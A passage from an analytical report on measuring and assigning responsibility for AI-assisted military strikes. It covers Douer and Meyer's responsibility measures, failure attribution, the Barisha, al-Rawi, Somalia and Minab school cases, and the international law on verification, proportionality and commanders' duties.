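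She departed from the recommendation in only 5 per cent of cases, so her share of 0.29 does not mean that she made 29 per cent of the decisions. The share also depends on the mix of sites. If the machine recommended approval for 90 per cent of them and she still followed 95 per cent of its recommendations of each kind, her share would rise to about 0.49. She would be treating the advice as before, but her decisions would be easier to predict without it. The total uncertainty about her decisions would therefore be smaller, while the uncertainty remaining once the advice was known would be the same, and so would make up a larger share of the total.

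Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon system whose operator has the final say. They calculated that the operator's share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator at telling targets from other objects. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They assume that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, and shares its designers' view of how serious each error is.

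People do not always behave as the model predicts. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students used the length of a rectangle and advice from a classification system to judge whether factory items were defective. When the rectangles were hard to tell apart and the system was good, the model predicted a human share of 12 per cent, but the measured share was 46 per cent. The students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the system, so a large human share does not guarantee good decisions.

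### Agreement that looks like deference

One objection to the model is that it gives an officer who independently agrees with the machine the same low score as one who defers to it. Suppose two officers each receive evenly split recommendations. The first has no useful opinion of her own and accepts the recommendation, except when she slips in one case out of 20. The second studies each file and decides before she sees the recommendation, and never changes her mind. If she and the machine are each right about 97.5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 95 per cent of files. The model gives both officers a share of about 0.29.

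The objection is correct, because the formula uses only the pattern of recommendations and decisions, which is the same for both officers. But the machine influenced them very differently. The careful officer would have made all the same decisions without it, while the other would have been guessing.

Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure the human's unique contribution. The careful officer does add little that the machine's output lacks, and replacing her with the machine would change only one decision in 20. That measure helps a designer decide whether a human check is worth having, but it is much less useful to an investigator who wants to know whether the machine led the officer to approve a strike.

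Running the calculation the other way separates the two officers. It divides the uncertainty left in the final decision, once the officer's own first judgement is known, by the total uncertainty in that decision. Like a switch rate, it requires a record of what each officer thought before she saw the advice. For the careful officer the result is 0, because she always keeps her first judgement. For the one who defers it is close to 1, because her first judgement reveals almost nothing about what she will decide. The two shares need not add up to one. For the careful officer they add up to 0.29, and the other 0.71 reflects information that both she and the machine had, so it cannot be assigned to either of them alone.

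The entropy share also cannot be calculated for a single past event, because one decision does not show how often anything happens. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore offer a measure for single events. It compares the probability a rational person would assign using all the evidence with the probabilities she would assign using only the machine's information and only her own. In their example, the machine's alert alone implies a 72 per cent chance of a real signal, the person's own observation alone implies 1 per cent, and the two together imply 8 per cent. The combined figure is much closer to the person's, so her share is 79 per cent.

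When the two sources imply the same probability, this measure always gives 0.5. Suppose the officer's own evidence and the machine's each put the chance that a site is military at 90 per cent, and she would approve anything above 80 per cent. Removing either source would leave the approval in place, so each scores 0 on the but-for test. The 0.5 fairly describes how the evidence was balanced, but it does not mean the machine caused half of the approval. The measure also describes what an ideal reasoner would do with the evidence, so an officer who never looked at her own evidence would get the same 0.5.

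### What better records would settle

Some uncertainty about influence comes from missing records. Someone investigating the approval at the depot may not know whether the ranking model used the detection as an input, which flag arrived first, or whether a retrained detector was running that day. These questions have definite answers. The detector scores 0 or 1 on the but-for test depending on whether the ranking model used the detection, and the order of the flags can change the ranking model's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 0.

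Even complete records would not always show which step caused a harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of AI agents that work across organisations, describes "diffuse causation", in which harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and no decisive step exists. According to the paper, only the participants as a group can then be said to have caused the harm. Better record-keeping helps in other cases, where the record is incomplete or the decisive step is hard to find.

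Some methods still pick out a single step. *DCFA* (2026), on finding the causes of failures in groups of AI agents, defines the decisive error as the one whose correction would restore the right result. If no single correction would do that, it selects the one that would reduce the failure most. Suppose the depot was correctly listed as military but out of use, and both flags were mistakes. Correcting either flag alone would have changed nothing, so the rule cannot choose between them. If the database entry was also wrong, it becomes the decisive error and neither flag is identified. This rule is useful for deciding which software to fix first, but an inquiry that relied on it could overlook two faulty components. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) more sensibly allows a failed run to have several plausible explanations, each with its own reasons.

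The officer who approved the flagged file presents a different difficulty. No log shows what she would have done without the flag, because that never happened. In that example, trials can narrow the possibilities to between 50 and 75 per cent. A further assumption can narrow them to one number, but that assumption would itself need to be justified.

Even with all the facts of the depot case known, the detector's influence is 0, 1/6 or 1/2, depending on the measure. Defining influence as how far a decision would have differed had an output been "different or absent" doesn't settle which value to use, because a different output and a missing one can have different effects, and the definition doesn't specify what the other components would do. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) advises researchers to report the baseline together with the attribution, and investigators of a strike could do the same. Other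 people can check the claim that the headquarters would have approved the depot without the detector's flag, as long as the ranking model had still flagged it, but they can check the claim that the detector was "one-sixth responsible" only if they are also given the measure and the baseline.

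## What investigators could establish about real strikes

Everyone knows what the detector did in the invented depot case, but after a real strike, outsiders often cannot determine whether a detector was involved. After one strike, the US military said it could not determine this either.

### A vehicle near Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, US forces attacked a vehicle carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm.

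The public did not learn of Maven's part in the attack until 2026, when Katrina Manson described it in her book *Project Maven*. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) retells her account, in which most US sensors were watching the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack.

If that is right, the detection probably mattered a lot, because nobody else had noticed the vehicle. But the software found only a vehicle, and Shabibi doesn't say why the commander treated it as a threat. The men were also driving very close to a raid, so soldiers or helicopter crews might have seen them a minute later without Maven. To estimate the detection's influence, an investigator would need to know how long before the attack the software found the vehicle and how the staff described the detection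 to the commander.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated the case, but never released the results. For more than six years, outsiders examining the case had no particular reason to ask about software.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, 2024

The strikes of 2 February 2024 in Iraq and Syria looked easier to investigate, because Schuyler Moore of US Central Command had said publicly that computer vision helped find the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that the night's strikes had killed one civilian. Its condolence letter to al-Rawi's family, dated 29 January 2025, did not describe the circumstances.

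*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, identified him as that civilian. When the investigators asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

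Airwars calls the two statements apparently contradictory, but both could be true if the internal investigators never looked for AI. In the hundreds of US military civilian-harm assessments that Airwars has reviewed, investigators never examined the technology used to select the target. The first statement is therefore weak evidence that the strike did not involve AI.

Moore's statement is better evidence that it did, but it is not conclusive, because she was describing a whole night of strikes on headquarters, rocket launchers and supply sites. A detector may have found the car, or analysts may have been following it already because of an intercepted call. Even if a detector found it, the error that killed al-Rawi may have been a failure to notice a man standing nearby. The case therefore supports only the conclusion that Central Command either kept no record linking detections to individual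 strikes or could not find one two years later.

### Somalia before and after Maven

When nobody can tell which strikes used AI, researchers can compare all strikes before and after its introduction. Shabibi and Airwars did this for Somalia in November 2026. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) cites Manson's report that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so it could count strikes and reported civilian deaths in the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

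| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The remaining 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the higher number of deaths per strike.

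The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is fairly weak. The published shares correspond to about nine harmful strikes before Maven and 31 or slightly more afterwards. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in four. Outside scrutiny may also have made later deaths more likely to be reported. Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) describes an Amnesty International investigation that disputed the Pentagon's claim of no civilian casualties in 2017.

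A larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2019). Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

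The pace of strikes was also rising before Maven. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times the previous year's number. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that period. The looser rules were also in force for about nine of the 24 months that Airwars counts as "before", so its comparison does not separate strikes under the old rules from strikes under the new ones. It also does not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the software.

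The study therefore doesn't show that Maven caused more civilian deaths, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it does. He concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair conclusion and a fair challenge to Palantir, which told him that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. But the data cannot rule out a benefit. Maven could have made each strike somewhat safer while the looser rules increased the danger by more.

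Manson's book also reports that the first Maven models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. These figures do not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

Researchers could improve the comparison by starting the "before" period in March 2017, or by adding a country where the rules loosened but Maven had not been deployed. A list of the strikes that used Maven would help far more, and only the Pentagon could supply one.

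### The school in Minab

Much more is public about the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, because dozens of officials have talked to reporters and anyone can buy satellite images of the site. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, but the US government has not publicly accepted that finding.

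Counts of the dead differ:

- Airwars (2026) gives at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy, in an assessment last updated on 8 October.
- Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).
- Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, in an investigation carried as Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.
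- Iranian officials told The New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of them to details on body bags and caskets.
- Iranian state media later gave 168 children and 14 adults, which makes 182.

The first three totals are close together, and the last is about 25 higher. The counts of children vary more than the totals, with Iranian state media counting 48 more than Drop Site. In every count, most of the dead were children.

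The timing is also uncertain. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m. A father told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit, followed within ten seconds by two more blasts. The Iranian Red Crescent says the school was attacked twice, 40 minutes apart, according to a July report from Turkey's Anadolu Agency. If the Red Crescent is right, someone may have had a chance to stop the second attack.

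### From naval base to Day 1 target

The school building had once been part of the naval base. By early 2016 a wall separated the two and the school had its own entrances, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carried the Post's reporting. Satellite images also show blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The American target database still classified the site as military.

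The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs that database. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. One person familiar with the process told the Post that either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA was probably responsible for this entry. It is also unclear what the building was mislabeled as. Another of the Post's sources said the military had identified it as a factory, while a third mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

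The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Iranian navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and logged a comment about them in a system that was not connected to the main database, so the comment did not reach the people preparing targets. Reviewers looked at the building several more times, but nobody updated the entry. One of CNN's sources says that a "separate surveillance tool" detected changes to the compound and that the finding never reached the main database. This may be another description of the 2019 comment or a second missed warning.

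Targeting staff then worked from old imagery. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a June New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old and did not show the school. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because imagery seven years old at the time of the strike would date from about 2019, and a commercial image from 2018 already shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and lines where pupils assembled. The military's imagery may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show these details. The signs may also have been visible but not recognised, in which case newer imagery would not have been enough without someone to study it.

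The databases did carry warnings that the information was old. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report on the same story by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that both MIDB and MARS showed that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency".

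These alerts do not seem to have singled out the school. If most of the older Iranian entries carried one, a commander could learn from it only that an entry was old, not that it was wrong. That makes the decision easier to understand, but such alerts are meant to make someone check an entry before using it.

Time was short because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets, and the military added hundreds of locations to the list in the final weeks. It is unclear whether the school was one of them. Analysts first updated mobile and more threatening targets, such as missile launchers, and left many fixed sites until later. This order made sense for launchers, which move, but the use of a building can also change over ten years.

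Staff would normally recheck a planned target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for computer vision to compare old and new images if something seemed odd. It is not known whether anyone did so for this site. US doctrine also includes an optional check, called target vetting, of the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but public accounts do not show whether Central Command did it.

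Specialists in protecting civilians did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg attributed the lack of a review to these cuts and to a separate decision not to involve the team in planning.

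Finally, some staff at Central Command expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials' account does not explain why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government kept primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but that users of tools like Maven often come to understand the tools differently from how the contract describes them. The staff may therefore have relied on a check that nobody had agreed to provide. It is also unclear whether the databases' own alerts appeared in Maven. If they did not, an officer working only in Maven would have seen no sign that an entry needed checking.

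### Whether Maven recommended the school

No first-hand report says that Maven recommended the site. Bloomberg's account comes closest. In it, staff fed the site, still classified as an IRGC facility, into Maven with other potential targets, and it "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". That wording leaves open whether the software made the recommendation or the staff did after working through the list in Maven.

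The Post reported in March that Maven identified targets for the operation, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, but the newspaper did not name the school as one of those targets.

The same article quotes a former senior defence official who warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. He said the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades, and he would have been surprised if the facility was not already on a list. According to The New York Times, officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data.

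Later accounts make stronger claims than these reports. NDTV's headline attributes the strike to an "AI kill chain", and The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither adds first-hand evidence about the school.

Even if Maven ranked the site highly, the ranking may have changed little. The IRGC's navy was already high on Central Command's list, so a human staff working from the same database might well have chosen the same building. Maven could have had more influence through speed. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Somebody might have noticed the school during those hours, though reviewers had missed it for years without Maven.

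### Four accounts of the cause

The main accounts come from people with different access and different interests:

- Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times on 11 March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected human error.
- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor on 18 March, relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists.
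- Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg in September that the strike resulted from many smaller failures. Their list included old intelligence, haste, the staff cuts and overreliance on the AI in Maven.
- A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Semafor's sources explained how the wrong entry got into the database, while Bloomberg's explained why nobody caught it, and overreliance on AI is also human behavior. Palantir's statement could also be true, because software can work as designed while its users expect it to do something it was not designed for.

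Bloomberg's sources are the best placed, since they took part in the inquiry and spoke after it had been submitted. But they were anonymous, they said they could not share everything, and officials may prefer to spread the blame across software and budget cuts. Semafor's sources mostly described how targeting normally works, which is weaker evidence of what happened in this case. Palantir has a commercial interest in its answer. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. He may well be right about what other software could have done, but that does not contradict Bloomberg's report that staff expected too much of the software they had.

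### Which corrections would have saved the school

For each reported failure, the table gives a judgement, based on the public accounts, of whether correcting that failure alone would probably have prevented the strike.

| Correction | Enough to prevent the strike? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reclassifies the site as a school | Very probably | A missile aimed at the base next door could still have hit it |
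| Commanders act on the warnings to re-verify | Probably | A hurried check could have confirmed the old label |
| The 2019 comment reaches the main database | Somewhat more likely than not | Later reviewers left the entry unchanged |
| Staff use a recent image | Somewhat more likely than not | Someone still had to recognise what it showed |
| The civilian-harm team keeps its ten members | Uncertain | Commanders might still not have consulted it |
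| Planners have several more weeks | Uncertain | The entry had been wrong for about ten years |
| Staff know that Maven will not catch old data | Uncertain | They might not have had time to check it themselves |

Correcting the entry is the clearest case, because experts told Semafor that a known school would have come off the target list. Acting on the warnings could also have worked, because analysts might have looked at the site again and seen the playground. If they had run out of time, commanders following the warnings would have had to leave the site off the first day's list.

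The effect of the staff cuts is harder to judge. Ten people working two eight-hour days would have had just under ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets. That could have been enough for a map search, and Semafor cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. But a full team could have done this only if commanders had asked it to, and the officials Bloomberg cited did not know whether the team's usual checks would have raised questions about the site.

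More time would probably have helped only if analysts had spent some of it on fixed sites. A better understanding of Maven would probably have helped only under the same condition, because staff who knew the software would not check the data could still have assumed that the DIA had.

At least two of these corrections would probably have prevented the strike on their own, so more than one failure passes the but-for test. The old database entry does not make the later failures irrelevant, and no single failure fully explains the strike. Still, the public evidence supports giving more weight to the entry and the bypassed warnings than to Maven. The same strike is quite easy to imagine without Maven, but hard to imagine with a correct entry.

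### What the Pentagon has not released

The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that the first two were finished within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third is a full review of the intelligence, usually by the DIA, and nobody had ordered it by early July. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a notable strike. A US official replied that the separate inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

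A general from outside Central Command led that inquiry and submitted his findings in April. Central Command has held them since and has let only a handful of officers see what interviewees said. An official told CNN that the delay was due to a need for further examination, because the failures went back years. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the work had been nearly complete for months.

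By mid-October the Pentagon still had not published the report. Advisers to Hegseth had told some staff that they intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but as drafted this may achieve little, because the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way. The Senate's draft would also compel the report's release, and negotiators were working on a joint version.

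The report may answer several questions that the leaks have not. The public does not know who approved the site, whether its own entry carried an alert, or which image the staff used. It also does not know what Maven displayed about the school, where the school stood in any ranking, or whether a language model summarised the file. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth about Maven's role, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the investigation. The report may still not show how Maven ranked the school, because the inquiry could establish that only if somebody had kept a record of the list as it stood in the last days of February.

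## What the law asks of commanders and states

Lawyers have assessed the Minab strike without knowing whether or how Maven ranked the school. The law of targeting is mostly about what people did to check a target, and investigators can often establish that without measuring how much any one component influenced the decision.

### Duties before a strike

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and also indiscriminate attacks, which include any attack not directed at a specific military objective. Article 52 defines a military objective as something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* stresses that last phrase because it requires planners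 to establish what a building is now, regardless of what it was ten years ago.

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians
- refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage (the rule of proportionality)

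They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

"Feasible" means practicable with the information, time and equipment available at that moment. A crew under fire may have only seconds, while the planners of the war's first day had a long military build-up in which to prepare. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) says the build-up gave them every incentive and opportunity to choose targets with the greatest care.

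Proportionality depends heavily on verification. If a staff believes that a school is an empty depot, it will expect almost no civilian deaths, and nearly any military advantage will seem to justify the strike. Even if software does that calculation perfectly, the result will be useless because the staff misidentified the building.

The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but a treaty rule also binds states outside the treaty if it has become customary international law. This happens when states generally follow a practice and accept it as a legal duty. Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, considers all three states bound by the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects and by the duty to take constant care to spare them. Lawyers widely regard the verification and proportionality rules as customary too. The US Department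 of War (2026) lists distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions among the requirements it follows.

States interpret these duties differently. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, notes that Australia, France and others interpret them as requiring accurate intelligence about protected sites before an attack. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires a good-faith judgement based on the available information. Since 2023, it has also described a duty to presume that an object is protected unless the information indicates otherwise.

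Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Whether this duty is also customary law is less settled, although the United States has long reviewed its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers also debate whether decision-support software is a "means or method" at all. A program that nominates targets can affect whom a force attacks at least as much as a gunsight does, but a very wide reading of the term would also cover maps and spreadsheets. It would be sensible to review software when a force relies on its output to decide what it may attack. A legal review of one version may not hold after the software is retrained, so a force that updates its software every 90 days would need a rule for which changes require a new review.

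### What a commander must know about a tool

International tribunals judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, not by what came out later. Sincere effort alone does not meet that standard. Another Just Security article criticises a military investigation of a strike against Islamic State that found no carelessness because the staff had apparently given their full effort. The article argues that carelessness should mean failing to take all feasible precautions. By that definition, hard-working officers can still be careless if they rely on a detector that nobody has tested in their terrain.

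Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target extends to the reliability of the software used to identify it. Commanders who attack from a distance depend on intelligence services, but they must still assess how reliable the intelligence is. The article applies the same requirement to software that filters or generates intelligence, and argues that having a human make the decision does not satisfy the duty if the system is opaque or poorly validated.

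This seems right, though "reliable" needs a more precise definition. The alerts from the launcher detector described earlier were right 98 per cent of the time in the supplier's test but 18 per cent of the time in the district. Suppose a colonel has one of these alerts and an independent radio intercept with a likelihood ratio of 9. She would put the chance of a launcher at 99.8 per cent using the supplier's figure, but at about 67 per cent using the district's, which means one such target in three would be something else. To rely on the alert reasonably, she needs an error rate measured in conditions like her own. She also needs to know how old the underlying data is, whether the version tested is the one now running, and which checks the software does not do. Some of the Central Command staff who prepared targets in Iran apparently did not know which checks their software did not do.

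Commanders need to know how often a detector fails and when, but they don't need to understand how it works. They fire missiles every day without understanding the guidance systems, and forces routinely collect failure rates for those missiles. Requiring this knowledge is harder to justify for junior officers. Kumar quotes commentators who point out that a measure feasible for a very senior commander may be far beyond a lower-level one. A colonel, for example, cannot commission a field trial, but if no error rate exists, she can treat a detector's alert as a lead and ask for other evidence.

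Better software can also make the duty more demanding. According to a report for the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), cited by Völkerrechtsblog, commanders must ensure the use of available technical means to identify targets. If a program can compare old and new images of a building in a minute, a commander has less excuse for skipping the comparison.

### Who answers, and what a court must find

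States, individual offenders and their commanders can all be responsible for the same strike, on different grounds.

| Who is responsible | What a court must find | Does a component's influence matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its forces broke a rule, for example by omitting a feasible check | No, unless the state only assisted another |
| The person who approved the strike | A guilty state of mind | Not its share, but what it showed her does |
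| Someone earlier in the chain | Knowledge, and a substantial contribution to a crime | Yes, roughly |
| A commander | A crime by subordinates that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Usually not |

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it cannot pass that responsibility to a supplier. On a strict reading of the law, hitting a school that was not a military objective is a violation. According to Just Security, the United States does not consider such a strike a violation if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. Either way, failing to take a feasible precaution is a separate violation. When one state supplies another with software or target lists, their influence on the strike matters legally, because the supplier's responsibility depends partly on whether its assistance contributed significantly to an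 unlawful strike.

For individuals, the dispute is over what state of mind a war crime requires. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge, and Just Security concludes that even gross negligence falls short. Kumar points to judgments of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that treated recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustifiable risk, as enough. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, criticizes the claim that such case law settles the matter for war crimes in general. The US military usually interprets "willfully" to mean "deliberately". Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) attributes part of the disagreement to legal training, since some lawyers from civil-law countries count recklessness as a form of intention and common-law lawyers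 are less likely to.

Under these tests, a court would want to know whether the officer's screen showed a confidence score of 0.55 or a warning about old data, because that bears on what she knew. It would not need to decide whether a detector was one-sixth responsible. A case against an engineer or analyst accused of helping her would raise a causal question, but the legal standard, "substantial", is much looser than any of the formal measures.

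Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them. Just Security describes command responsibility as requiring knowledge or the conscious disregard of clear information, but the statute sets that test for civilian superiors. The doctrine applies only if subordinates committed a crime, so a general who let a target database deteriorate for ten years would not be liable under it if none of his subordinates had a guilty state of mind.

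A commander might be liable under ordinary military law. According to Just Security, the most realistic charge after a strike based on old data is dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and at least negligently failed to perform it. They would not have to prove that the service member intended to hit a school. The offence does not apply to civilian officials or company engineers.

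### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that military AI creates a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed for serious harm. With decision support, the gap would come from the "many hands" problem, in which each person in the chain may have acted acceptably and may not have known enough to be guilty of a crime.

A state is legally responsible for violations by its forces whether or not any individual is held responsible. Kumar notes that the state owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. In practice, the Pentagon tends to make ex gratia payments without admitting wrongdoing. After US forces struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It imposed minimal discipline and said that the term "war crimes" was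 typically reserved for intentional acts.

Kunduz also shows that the gap can exist without AI, as does the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reportedly resulted from an outdated map. But software can widen it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites the argument that an operator who wrongly overrides a system will take the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the machine. The gap is real in criminal law, but much smaller once state responsibility and dereliction of duty are included.

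### Is human approval enough?

Armed forces often defend decision support by pointing to the person who approves each strike. They have a good case. The duties in Article 57 already fall on people, whatever tools they use, and commanders have long relied on staffs and maps. A named approver also gives investigators somebody to question. Extra restrictions could keep out software that would have identified a target as a school.

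The weakness of this position is that an approval can be lawful in form and still involve almost no checking. Amoroso and colleagues therefore argue that "meaningful human control", a standard developed for autonomous weapons, must also apply to decision support. They want decision-makers to be able to judge whether the software's inferences are true, assess its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. In their view, the human's most important role is to act as a fail-safe by catching the machine's errors, which takes time.

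Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time shortage. In nuclear early warning, time is inherently short because a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect the launch sooner, but if it saves four minutes and people need six to verify the alarm, they end up with less time. In Gaza, they argue, superiors created the shortage. An Israeli source told +972 that officers felt judged by how many targets they generated. Amoroso and colleagues want a clear division of responsibility, training in scepticism, and systems that slow users down at high-stakes decisions.

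Their argument about time is convincing, but one of their legal claims goes too far. They argue that because Lavender reportedly erred in about 10 per cent of cases, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of hitting impermissible targets and so violated the rules on distinction and proportionality. But some errors are virtually certain in any large campaign. Even a 1 per cent error rate would produce about 130 wrong targets among the 13,000 that US forces struck in Iran. The better complaint is about precautions. If the reported 20-second check was typical, the army omitted feasible checks that might have caught many of the errors.

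Wood and colleagues object to debating "AI" as a single thing. They quote the writer Paul Scharre's comparison of AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and argue that criticisms of one type of system often do not apply to another. For example, Clearview AI's facial recognition, which the company offered to Ukraine, raises questions about misidentified people and images scraped from the internet, but a program that schedules aircraft does not.

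Deciding what counts as one system is difficult. Palantir's MetaConstellation, another example from Wood and colleagues, combines image detection, text analysis, automatic alerts and a chat interface, and some errors arise only as information passes between such parts. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the context of use usually matters more than the system. Their approach is compatible with extended human control, because the duty to verify applies to every strike even though the evidence needed to trust a tool differs between a face matcher and a language model.

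### The rules in late 2026

No treaty specifically covers decision-support software, so the general law of targeting applies to it. The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but only for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions cueing targets to operators and prioritizing those targets. MSS does both, but it is not part of a weapon. The directive therefore covers a Patriot battery that cues a target to its crew, but probably not a headquarters map that cues the same target to a staff officer.

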